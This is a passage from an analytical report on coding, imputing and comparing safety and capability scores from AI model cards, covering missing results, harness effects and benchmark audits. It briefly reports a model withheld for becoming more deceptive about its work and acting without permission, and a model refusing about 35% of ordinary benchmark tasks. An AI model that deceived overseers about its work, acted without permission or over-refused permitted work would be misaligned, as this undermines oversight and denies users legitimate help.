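Withheld results usually leave more evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Such statements are good evidence for a "withheld" code. The withheld material can also change an assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review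 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

A withheld result can still add information to the dataset. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets developers provide a third-party attestation when they reasonably believe that publishing the details would not be in the public interest. If the third party confirms that a score was below some threshold, the coder can record that threshold in a separate column, and the analyst can treat it as an upper bound on the missing value.

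Coding a question as "not applicable" removes its points from the denominator. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies on how well they disclose changes to models already in use. Two of the 29 questions compare a company's chatbot with the version it offers to programmers, so they don't apply to a company without a comparable chatbot. OpenAI got 23 points out of 37, or 62.2%. Cohere got 22, apparently out of 35, judging by its published score of 62.9%. Cohere therefore ranks second by points but first by percentage. If the two inapplicable questions had counted as failures, it would have scored 59.5%.

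Coders also miss information that companies have published. OpenAI spread its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) over many web pages, with a PDF version and a change log, so someone who reads only the page with the obvious title may leave a cell empty for something disclosed on another page. Abraham and Bucknall handled this problem well. When every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall treated the zero as a claim to disprove and searched company documentation, archived pages and the appendices of cards for a counterexample. They found none for their main negative finding, that no company published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it tested.

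However, the rule covers only questions on which every company failed. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the cited evidence justified each score. This check is more likely to catch undeserved points than overlooked disclosures. A blank for one company should therefore get the same search as a blank for all of them, particularly if the company publishes its results in several places, as Google DeepMind does.

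After all this work, many cells will still be "unknown". Coders should leave them that way, because a guess that a company "probably didn't run it" looks like a finding once it is in the table.

### Three ways for data to be missing

Following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. Let Y be a model's score, let X be the characteristics the dataset records for every model, and let R be 1 if the score is in the dataset and 0 if it isn't.

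Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a blank is the same for every model, whatever its score or characteristics: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1). This might happen if a program that converts the cards from PDF loses a few tables at random. The analyst then has fewer scores, but the remaining ones are still a fair sample.

Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of a blank depends on recorded characteristics but, once those are taken into account, doesn't depend on the score: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X). The name is confusing because such blanks can follow a clear pattern. Suppose developers with small safety teams publish fewer jailbreak results, but among developers with teams of the same size, those that publish do no better or worse than those that don't. If the dataset records team size, an analyst can correct for the difference by comparing developers whose teams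 are the same size.

Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance of a blank depends on the score even after the analyst accounts for the recorded characteristics. For example, a developer might measure a 40% jailbreak rate and leave it out because it is embarrassing.

The published scores alone cannot show whether the other scores are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on numbers that nobody outside the company has seen. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as third-party tests or results that become public later.

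Data can be missing "not at random" even when a company behaves well. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had become more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without permission. Cancelling was presumably the right decision, and OpenAI discussed its reasons openly. But a dataset with one row per released model has no row for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did badly. The omission doesn't matter in a study of what the public can use, but it removes one of the most informative cases from a study of whether OpenAI's training methods are producing better-aligned models.

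Withholding information for security reasons has a similar effect, because a developer has the most reason to withhold the details of a bioweapons test when the model does well on it.

### Silence as zero

In a disclosure index, an empty cell should count as zero if the indicator applies and the coder has searched properly, because the index measures whether the developer published something. The total is the same whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result, but the separate codes let a reader see how many of these zeros have a stated reason.

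Filling an empty cell with zero in a column of safety scores invents a test result. If a company that publishes no jailbreak rate is given 0%, it looks perfectly secure. On a refusal test, where higher is better, a zero would make the model look as if it had complied with every forbidden request. Dropping the empty cells can also mislead, because the average of the remaining companies describes the whole group only if the companies that didn't report would have scored about the same.

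If there is no penalty for leaving out results, companies can benefit from hiding bad ones. That is a good reason to print a disclosure score next to the safety score, but it doesn't justify filling an empty cell with a made-up test result.

The largest study of what developers leave out shows how zeros can affect a comparison. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models. They rated each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for X", 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand them. (A "we check for X" is also the sort of evidence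 that supports the code "run but not reported".)

They then did the same with material published after release. The first version of the study used 183 such sources, and the later version, for a 2026 conference, used 248. The later version's abstract calls all 248 third-party, but a footnote says that 17 come entirely from developers and 20 combine a developer's results for its own models with results for other companies' models. The other 211 are purely third-party.

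First-party reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party evaluations 2.64. Much of this gap probably arises because a developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits. The third-party average can't include zeros in the same way. Third parties published almost nothing on labour conditions, so if omitted subjects counted as zeros, even perfect marks on the other six would give an average of only 18/7, or 2.57. The comparison therefore seems to mix coverage with detail for developers but not for third parties. Outsiders probably do write up their tests more thoroughly, since few developers reached the top level on any subject, but measuring the difference would require comparing only the evaluations that exist.

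### What developers leave out

The zeros are suitable for measuring coverage, and they show large differences between subjects. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Only 15 of their 186 reports (8%) included anything on the labour of data workers and moderators.

Environmental reporting fell from an average of 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in the first three quarters of 2025, based on Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages weighted by the number of models. The decline in reporting on bias is less clear. It averaged 0.94 in 2022 and 0.57 in 2025, but the last quarter in the data, at 1.09, was the highest since early 2023. These averages also cover different companies in different years.

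Following one company over time gives better evidence. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These declines in reporting don't establish that the companies stopped testing, and Meta's vague mentions suggest that it still did some.

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that developers often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation.

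Others described more ordinary obstacles. Many of these subjects have no good tests, and designing them takes a long time. Non-profits lack staff. Some suppliers of computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common each motive is, and Reuel and colleagues got few responses from outside Europe and North America. The interviewees talked about avoiding subjects, but nobody quoted in the study described running a particular test, getting a bad score and deleting it. The difference affects how to analyse the blanks. If American companies stopped reporting on bias in 2025 whatever their scores were, the blanks could be missing at random, because they depend on country and date, which a dataset can record. They are not missing at random if only the companies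 with bad scores stopped reporting.

### Is it selective reporting?

There is decent evidence that developers choose which subjects to report on selectively, publishing what makes them look good. For example, the difficulty of measurement can't fully explain the fall in environmental reporting, because developers used to do it. Attributing a particular empty cell to selective reporting requires more evidence, because there are several innocent explanations to rule out. These explanations lead to different predictions, which helps to tell them apart.

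A developer may drop a test because its models have become too good at it, which is why OpenAI replaced its old refusal test. In that case, the last published scores should be close to the maximum. The missing scores would then be good, and an analyst who assumed they were bad would be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. If the last published scores were mediocre, this explanation is unconvincing.

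Security concerns can explain why a company leaves out the details of a test on biological weapons. They are a much weaker reason for hiding that the test took place, and they can't explain why a company says nothing about bias or electricity use. A company with a real security concern can also ask an outsider to attest to the result.

Lack of time is a plausible explanation for an empty cell when the developer is small or wrote the card in the week of a launch. The results should then appear later, as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so coders should check empty cells again after a few months. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation when a large developer stops reporting a test that it ran on its last three models and already has the software to run.

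If developers are instead suppressing bad scores, the missing scores that third parties later report should tend to be worse than the ones developers published. Researchers could check this by collecting such cases, although formal tests for publication bias would need many more results than they are likely to find.

Third-party results are an imperfect standard for this check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that reporting bias may not always run in the same direction, and that neither academic attack papers nor developers' reports are an unbiased census. A paper about a new jailbreak is easier to publish if the jailbreak works. Outsiders can also attack a model more thoroughly when they can download its weights, and may find more failures in open models for that reason alone.

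Economic theory gives another reason to be suspicious of empty cells, but only under certain conditions. In the early 1980s, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers should disclose what they know if disclosure costs nothing and everyone knows they have the information. Buyers assume the worst of silent sellers, so the best of these disclose, which makes the rest look worse, until only the worst are silent. If both conditions held for model cards, readers could treat every blank as a terrible score. They can't do so when they don't know whether a company has a result to disclose, because a company with a bad score can then pass for one that never ran the test. This is why it matters to separate "not run" from "run but not reported", and why requiring a reason for each omission would be so useful.

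### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can calculate how much missing scores could matter without knowing why they are missing. Suppose ten developers have one model each. Six report jailbreak success rates of 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16%, all measured in the same way, and four report nothing. The mean of the six reported rates is 8%.

A success rate can't be below 0% or above 100%. If all four silent developers have a rate of 0%, the mean for the ten is

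(6 × 8 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 4.8%

and if all four have a rate of 100%, it is

(6 × 8 + 4 × 100) / 10 = 44.8%.

If the six reported rates are correct, the true mean lies between 4.8% and 44.8%. The width of this range is always the missing share multiplied by the length of the scale, here 0.4 × 100 = 40 percentage points. Adding more developers to the dataset therefore doesn't narrow the range if 40% of them also don't report a rate.

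Resolving even one blank narrows the range. If one of the four blanks is "not applicable", the group shrinks to nine developers and the range to 5.3–38.7%. If a coder instead finds in a separate report that one of the missing rates is 12%, the range becomes 6.0–36.0%. Spending an afternoon looking for one missing value can help more than any statistical technique.

A range of 40 points is still too wide for most purposes. The economist Charles Manski, who did much to develop this approach, recommends starting with the bounds that need no assumptions and then adding assumptions openly, so that readers can see what each one contributes:

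| Assumption about the four silent developers | Mean for all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8–44.8% |
| Their average is no better than that of the six | 8.0–44.8% |
| None has a rate above 30% | 4.8–16.8% |
| Both of these | 8.0–16.8% |
| Their average is the same as that of the six | 8.0% |

The result depends mostly on the 30% cap, so the cap needs a good defence. For example, an independent evaluator might have run similar attacks on all four models and succeeded at most 20% of the time, which would leave ten percentage points as a margin for differences between the tests. Attestations could also justify the cap. It is reasonable to assume that developers that report no result are no better on average than those that do if they probably ran the test and chose not to publish, but not if some of them retired the test because hardly any attacks still worked.

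People who average the published scores and call the result an industry average are making the assumption in the last row. It is the strongest assumption in the table, and they usually don't state it.

### Imputation, selection models and sensitivity analysis

Multiple imputation fills each blank with many plausible values. The analyst fits a statistical model that predicts scores from recorded characteristics, such as an AI model's size and release date, and draws a value for each blank from the range of predictions. Doing this 50 times produces 50 complete datasets and 50 means. The average of the means is the estimate, and the spread between them shows how much uncertainty the blanks add. In its usual form, the method is valid only if the scores are missing at random.

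In the example there are no recorded characteristics, so the analyst can only draw from a distribution fitted to the six known rates. With a bell curve, this gives a mean of 8% and a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 11.5%. The lower end is impossible, since the mean can't be below 4.8%. The bell curve causes this error by allowing negative jailbreak rates, and a more suitable curve would fix it. The more serious problem is that the upper end has dropped from 44.8% to 11.5% without any new data, only because the analyst assumed that developers who didn't report a rate resemble those who did.

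Recording more characteristics would make that assumption more believable, but there are too few companies to estimate their effects. With six reported scores, an imputation model that uses three characteristics has four numbers to estimate, which leaves only two data points to spare. Including several AI models per company helps less than it seems to, because a company that doesn't publish a test result for one model often doesn't publish it for the next. In the Free Systems collection, which OpenAI and Anthropic dominate, an imputation model would be fitted mostly to those two companies' scores and then used to fill in everyone else's.

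Selection models are meant for scores that are missing not at random. They include an equation for the decision to report, in which the chance of reporting can depend on the score itself. A simplified version shows how this works:

- If every developer has a 60% chance of reporting, whatever its score, the six published rates are representative and the mean is 8%.
- If developers with rates below 10% always report, and those above 10% report one time in three, the published rates of 12% and 16% each stand for three developers. The mean is then (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 3 × 12 + 3 × 16) / 10 = 10.4%.

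Under both rules, we would expect six reports from ten developers, so the published data give no reason to prefer either rule. If developers with rates above 20% never report, reweighting the published scores can't show how many such developers there are or how high their rates are.

Economists usually deal with this by looking for a variable that affects whether a company reports but is unrelated to its score. A law that forces some developers to publish might qualify, but such laws tend to apply to the largest developers, whose models probably also differ in jailbreak resistance. Without such a variable, the answer depends heavily on the distribution the analyst assumes for the scores, and ten companies are far too few to check that assumption.

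Strategic silence also causes a problem for selection models, which need a reasonably stable rule for who reports. Companies can change that rule over time. A developer might withhold a mediocre score in March and publish the same score in June, after a competitor has published a worse one.

A sensitivity analysis is more modest and, for a dataset of this size, more useful. Instead of estimating how much worse the silent developers are, the analyst tries out different values. If their average is δ percentage points higher than that of the six, the mean for all ten is

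8 + 0.4 × δ.

With δ = 10 the mean is 12%, and with δ = 30 it is 20%. The analyst can also work backwards from a conclusion. For example, the claim that the average jailbreak rate is below 15% fails if δ is at least 17.5, meaning that the four developers that did not report a rate average at least 25.5%. Readers can then judge whether 25.5% is plausible for those companies, given what third parties have found, which is much easier than judging whether the data are missing at random.

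Coding the empty cells narrows the range in such an analysis, because the analyst can make different assumptions for different kinds of blank. Say one of the four silent developers retired the test after its last three models all scored about 2%, and the analyst assumes that its new model would too. An outside evaluator has attested that a second developer's rate is below 30%. Nothing is known about the other two, so their rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The mean for all ten developers then lies between 5.0% and 28.0%, and the two cells marked "unknown" account for 20 of the 23 percentage points in that range.

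## When two published scores measure the same thing

If two models both have a number in the column for a test, it is tempting to subtract one from the other. That is only legitimate if the scores are comparable, meaning that any difference between them comes from the models or from chance. A shared test name doesn't guarantee this. Eight conditions have to match:

| Condition | What goes wrong if it differs |
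|---|---|
| Model version | The scores belong to different models with the same name |
| Test version and subset | One model faced easier questions |
| Answer format | Guessing and elimination helped one model more |
| Elicitation | One model had more time, attempts or tools |
| Active safeguards | One score includes refusals, or answers from a substitute model |
| Harness | The software posed the questions or read the answers differently |
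| Metric | The same word stands for different quantities |
| Scoring rule | Unanswered questions count as wrong in one score and drop out of the other |

Some of these mismatches are easy to miss. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 tests from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, on three older open models and compared the score for each answer with the official one. They couldn't compare scores on the Entity-Matching test because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the source data, so the same procedure picked different examples. On another test, the official answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score.

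Metrics with the same name can also differ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs average the model's error over tokens (the word fragments it reads) and others over whole words. Batzner and colleagues give Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the same text as 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although its total error is identical. Raising the per-token figure to the power of the number of tokens per word, about 1.28 here, gives the exact per-word figure. For OPT-6.7B the exponent is about 1.05, so no single exponent works for every model.

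Scoring rules matter most when a model refuses or runs out of time. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning in AI models, counts unfinished tasks as incorrect on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, whereas SecureBio left refused questions out of its virology score. A model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 right would score 60% under ARC Prize's rule and 75% under SecureBio's.

Active safeguards can even mix two models in one score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not the response, so a tester who kept only the responses would have credited Fable with Opus's work. The evaluators separately compared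 Fable with other models on the tasks it had answered alone and on those where Opus had contributed. Even with this split, the tasks Fable answered alone presumably include fewer science questions than the full test, and the score on the others partly reflects Opus's work.

How much this matters depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, also let Opus step in when it tested Fable 5, and found that this happened on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of real-world work. On Program Bench, however, Fable's filters block the tasks, so the score of 84–93% that the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports belongs to Mythos 5 only.

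### Two formats of one virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. In its single-answer format, a model picks one option. In the harder multiple-response format, it must select every correct statement from a list, with no partial credit. OpenAI's o3 and o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format, but in the multiple-response format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. How the two models compare on virology knowledge therefore seems to depend on the format.

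Requiring a model to judge every statement in a question correctly can widen the gap between two models' scores. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets all five right 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and one that judges 81% correctly does so 35% of the time (0.81⁵). A four-point gap in accuracy on statements becomes a nine-point gap in the score. The single-answer format has the opposite effect, because a model can often find the best option without being sure about the rest. Real questions vary in length and the judgements aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

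All three companies that Reed and colleagues studied used some version of this test. A column headed "virology test" could easily put one company's single-answer score next to another's multiple-response score. That comparison would be misleading, since o3's own scores on the two formats differ by 15 points.

### LLaMA 65B and the harness

In the best-known harness problem, from 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU under HELM and 48.8 under another popular harness, lm-eval-harness. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points.

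Staff at Hugging Face traced the difference in scores to how the programs scored answers. HELM checked whether the model produced the letter of the correct option. At the time, lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of the four options. A model can be good at producing the correct letter without giving the highest probability to the full text of the correct option.

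It would be convenient if each harness simply added or removed a fixed number of points, but results that Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, show otherwise:

| | Claude Code harness | CORE-Agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raises Opus 4.5's score by about 36 points and lowers Opus 4.1's by about nine, so a harness correction estimated on one model would be badly wrong for the other. Opus 4.5 scores below Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent and far above it with Claude Code.

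### ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

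ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming a harness. Both models scored much lower on the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra got 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and Fable 5.2 got 79%, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's model therefore leads by about two points on the *Results* page but trails by almost nine on the Standard harness. GPT-6.2's 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Fable's 97.72% is so far above its Standard score that it presumably came from the equivalent setup for Anthropic's models.

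More detail is available for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives its score at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about three points on the Provider Adapter. More effort doesn't always raise the score, since Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Knowing the effort level is therefore of limited use unless you also know the harness.

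The 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement is the best of six close results, and the gap between it and the 98.6% at maximum effort could be chance. Some models get fewer tries. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but the testers had time to run only one effort level, so the score may understate what that model could do.

The *Results* page also lists GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78% from July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness, which didn't retain the model's reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in that explanation, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later confirmed that the harness has a large effect. If July's official harness was essentially the current Standard one, the like-for-like rise was from 7.78% to 62.7%, which is still huge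 but is about 55 points instead of 92.

The more informative score depends on the question. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what each can do with its developer's tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as more informative, but for dangerous capabilities the higher figure is usually more relevant, because people who want to misuse a model will use whatever works best.

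### Keeping the conditions with the score

Batzner and colleagues propose a common record format that stores the conditions next to the score. Each record describes one run of an evaluation and has five blocks:

- **Source.** Who produced the result, whether it comes from a document or directly from a test run, and whether the tester is the model's developer or someone independent.
- **Model.** The model's name, written as developer/model, and the online service or local software that ran it. The same model can give different answers on different services.
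- **Configuration.** Settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the answers), the maximum length of an answer, and the tools available.
- **Results.** One entry for each metric, with the dataset, the score, the range of possible scores, whether lower is better, and any measure of uncertainty.
- **Individual answers.** An optional file with each question, the model's answer and its score.

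The record must also name the harness. Most of the detailed settings are optional, and contributors leave out any they don't know instead of entering a default. This was sensible because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results. Both LLaMA scores can be valid records in it, and readers can see from the harness field why they differ.

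*Evaluation Cards* draws on this collection and gives every score a path with five levels. The *family* is a group of related tests. The *composite* is a named package that combines several tests, if there is one. Then come the individual *benchmark*, the *split* (a part of the benchmark, such as one subject or programming language), and the *metric*. For example, the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes:

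MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced math → accuracy

The path prevents someone from comparing an algebra score with a score for all of mathematics, but it identifies only what the test measured. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would have the same path because both come from the same set of semi-private games and use the same metric. A reader needs the harness and the configuration to tell them apart.

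### A refusal score as a full record

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the gore refusal test, from OpenAI's July card, looks like this in the format:

| Block | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Type | Document |
| | Organization | OpenAI |
| | Tester's relationship to the model | First-party |
| | Date of the test | *blank* |
| Model | Name | openai/gpt-5.6-sol |
| | Exact version | *blank* |
| | Service that ran it | *blank* |
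| Configuration | Harness and version | Unknown |
| | Temperature and maximum length | *blank* |
| | Reasoning effort | *blank* |
| | Additional details | Product filters switched off |
| Results | Benchmark and split | Challenging prompts, gore |
| | Dataset | Private |
| | Metric | Share of acceptable replies, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| | Grader and version | *blank* |
| | Score | 0.708 |
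| | Number of conversations | *blank* |
| | Uncertainty | *blank* |
| Individual answers | Prompts and replies | *blank* |

The coder still has to look for the missing values in the rest of the card and in OpenAI's other documents, and should then give a reason code to each field that remains blank. The harness field is required, so the coder has to enter "unknown", and a program that counts completed fields should treat that word as a blank. The filters appear under "additional details" because the format has no field for active safeguards. That is a shortcoming for safety tests, where a filter can determine the result.

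The missing number of conversations matters because it affects the score's margin of error. If the test has 65 conversations, as the scores suggest, the 95% interval around 0.708 is about 11 percentage points either way. With 650, it would be about 3.5. The missing grader version also matters because OpenAI warns that its graders have changed. The test date would be useful, but it probably wouldn't change anyone's conclusion.

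### Matching names

These checks only work if a program can recognize that two records concern the same model and the same test. Even a small spelling difference can cause one model to be listed as two. In Batzner and colleagues' list of the most frequently tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 runs and move into second place, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211.

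*Evaluation Cards* matches model and benchmark names in steps. The program first looks for the exact name in a list of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capitalization and punctuation, so "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match. Next it removes any suffix on a short list, such as those for compressed copies of a model. If a name still doesn't match, the program leaves it unchanged and flags it for a person to review. It files a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 under GPT-4o but keeps the date in the record.

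To test the matching, the team checked random samples of 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The program had correctly matched 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. If errors were independent, it would match all three names correctly for about 66% of results (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The true share could be higher, because common names are probably easier to match and the sample gave rare names equal weight. It could be lower for new data, because the team had refined the rules on this same collection.

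Matching errors can create disagreements or hide them. *Evaluation Cards* reports a conflict over Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may well have tested different ones. If a program instead treats one test as two, it will miss that two organizations reported scores on the same test.

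Even an exact match between model names may not be enough. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one score for two models in a single row, "GPT-6.2 (Astra · Sol)". Conversely, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names but share an underlying model. Because model cards cover only dozens of models, it makes sense to have a program suggest matches and a person confirm each one.

### An audit of 102,000 results

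*Evaluation Cards* used these records to check 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. The main findings have different denominators, which are easy to mix up:

| Finding | Denominator |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one field needed to repeat the test | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path |
| First-party rows fill 0.0% of these fields on average, and third-party rows 16.6% | 180 model-benchmark pairs with both kinds of result |
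| 98.2% have only one reporting party | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| 51.9% (94) show scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 181 groups with scores from several organizations |

The 96.5% rests on a very short list of fields, so it doesn't show that hardly any test is repeatable. For ordinary tests, the list consists of temperature and maximum answer length. Tests of agents, which act over many steps, also need the harness, a plan and the limits on the run. Maximum length alone is missing from 95.6% of the combinations. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so a few of the missing temperatures may really be "not applicable". A record with every listed field can still omit a setting that affects the score. For example, MMLU isn't an agent test, so both LLaMA records could pass this check without including the harness that caused the difference.

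The comparison between first-party and third-party results is fairer than most because it covers the same models and benchmarks. Still, the 180 pairs are a small and unusual group, since most models don't have both kinds of result for the same benchmark. The way results enter the collection probably also affects the comparison, because harness logs contain the settings automatically and outsiders are more likely than large developers to contribute logs. So the 0.0% shows that developers' settings are absent from the collection, but a few might be in the original model cards.

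For 98.2% of the pairs, nobody can check one organization's score against another's. Only 0.8% of safety benchmark results in the collection come solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. But the 0.8% is weak evidence about the safety results in model cards, which are full of tests that can only have first-party results, such as OpenAI's private gore test. The collection must contain very few of these tests.

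*Evaluation Cards* gives two rates of disagreement. About 900 pairs have more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of these, or roughly 65, show a difference above the threshold. The paper presents this as equivalent to the 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), but apparently only those 181 groups contain scores that the program could compare, and most of the 900 pairs have none. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often organizations disagree when their scores can be compared, though it still includes any false matches, such as the possible one for Llama 3.2.

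### Why a uniform 5% threshold is too crude

The audit flags a disagreement if

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible score − minimum possible score) > 0.05

whatever the test. This ignores sampling error. Suppose a model can answer half of a large pool of questions, and two organizations each draw their own random sample from it. With 100 questions each, their scores will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time, even though nothing is wrong. With 1,000 questions each, this happens about 2% of the time. Some of the 94 flagged groups could therefore be nothing but chance, and the published figures don't show how many.

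The threshold also misses differences that matter for safety. If one organization reports a jailbreak success rate of 1% and another reports 5%, the program doesn't flag the gap because it is only four points, although attackers succeeded five times as often in the second organization's test. Some metrics, such as perplexity, have no maximum, so the formula doesn't work for them.

A better rule would divide the difference by its standard error, which is √(SE₁² + SE₂²) for two independent scores, and flag results above about 2. It would not flag small differences from small tests, but it would flag the jailbreak example if both organizations had made a few hundred attempts. However, calculating a standard error usually requires the number of test items, which is available for only 30% of rows on average across the 31 formats in Batzner and colleagues' collection.

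### When to compare

A researcher has to grade the comparability of each pair of scores, because GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is comparable with Fable 5.2's 79% but not with Fable 5.2's 97.72%. When the scores come from different companies, an unknown test condition should count as a mismatch. Within a single table, it is reasonable to assume the developer tested its models under the same conditions unless the card indicates otherwise. That assumption is weaker for scores from two different cards by the same company, as OpenAI's warning about its refusal scores shows.

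Two scores can sometimes be compared despite a mismatch. Some measures, such as perplexity, have an exact conversion. If the card gives the number of refusals, the researcher can apply one scoring rule to both models. A third party may also have measured how much the condition matters. For GPT-6 Astra on the Provider Adapter, effort made a difference of about three points, so a researcher could allow a margin of that size. Item response models and other statistical methods can also link two tests that share enough AI models or questions.

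| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare directly | All eight conditions match, and the difference is larger than chance would explain | GPT-6 Astra and another model on the Standard harness, with the same games and the same approach to choosing the effort level |
| Compare with an adjustment | A known condition differs, and there is a conversion or a measured effect for these models | Perplexity per token and per word |
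| Compare only within a company | Some conditions are unknown, but the developer probably kept them the same | The gore scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July card |
| Do not compare | A condition differs and nobody knows its effect, or conditions are unknown across companies | o3's single-answer virology score and another company's multiple-response score |

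## Putting different safety tests on a common scale

Companies often use different tests for the same risk. Suppose one developer reports that model A replied safely to 80% of the harmful requests in test 1, and another reports that model B replied safely to 60% of those in test 2. Even if both developers ran their tests in the same way, these numbers don't show which model resists harmful requests better, because test 2 may be much harder.

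Let each developer also report two more of its own models:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 80% (A) | 80% |
| Middle model | 70% | 70% |
| Worst model | 60% | 60% (B) |

### Three kinds of rescaling

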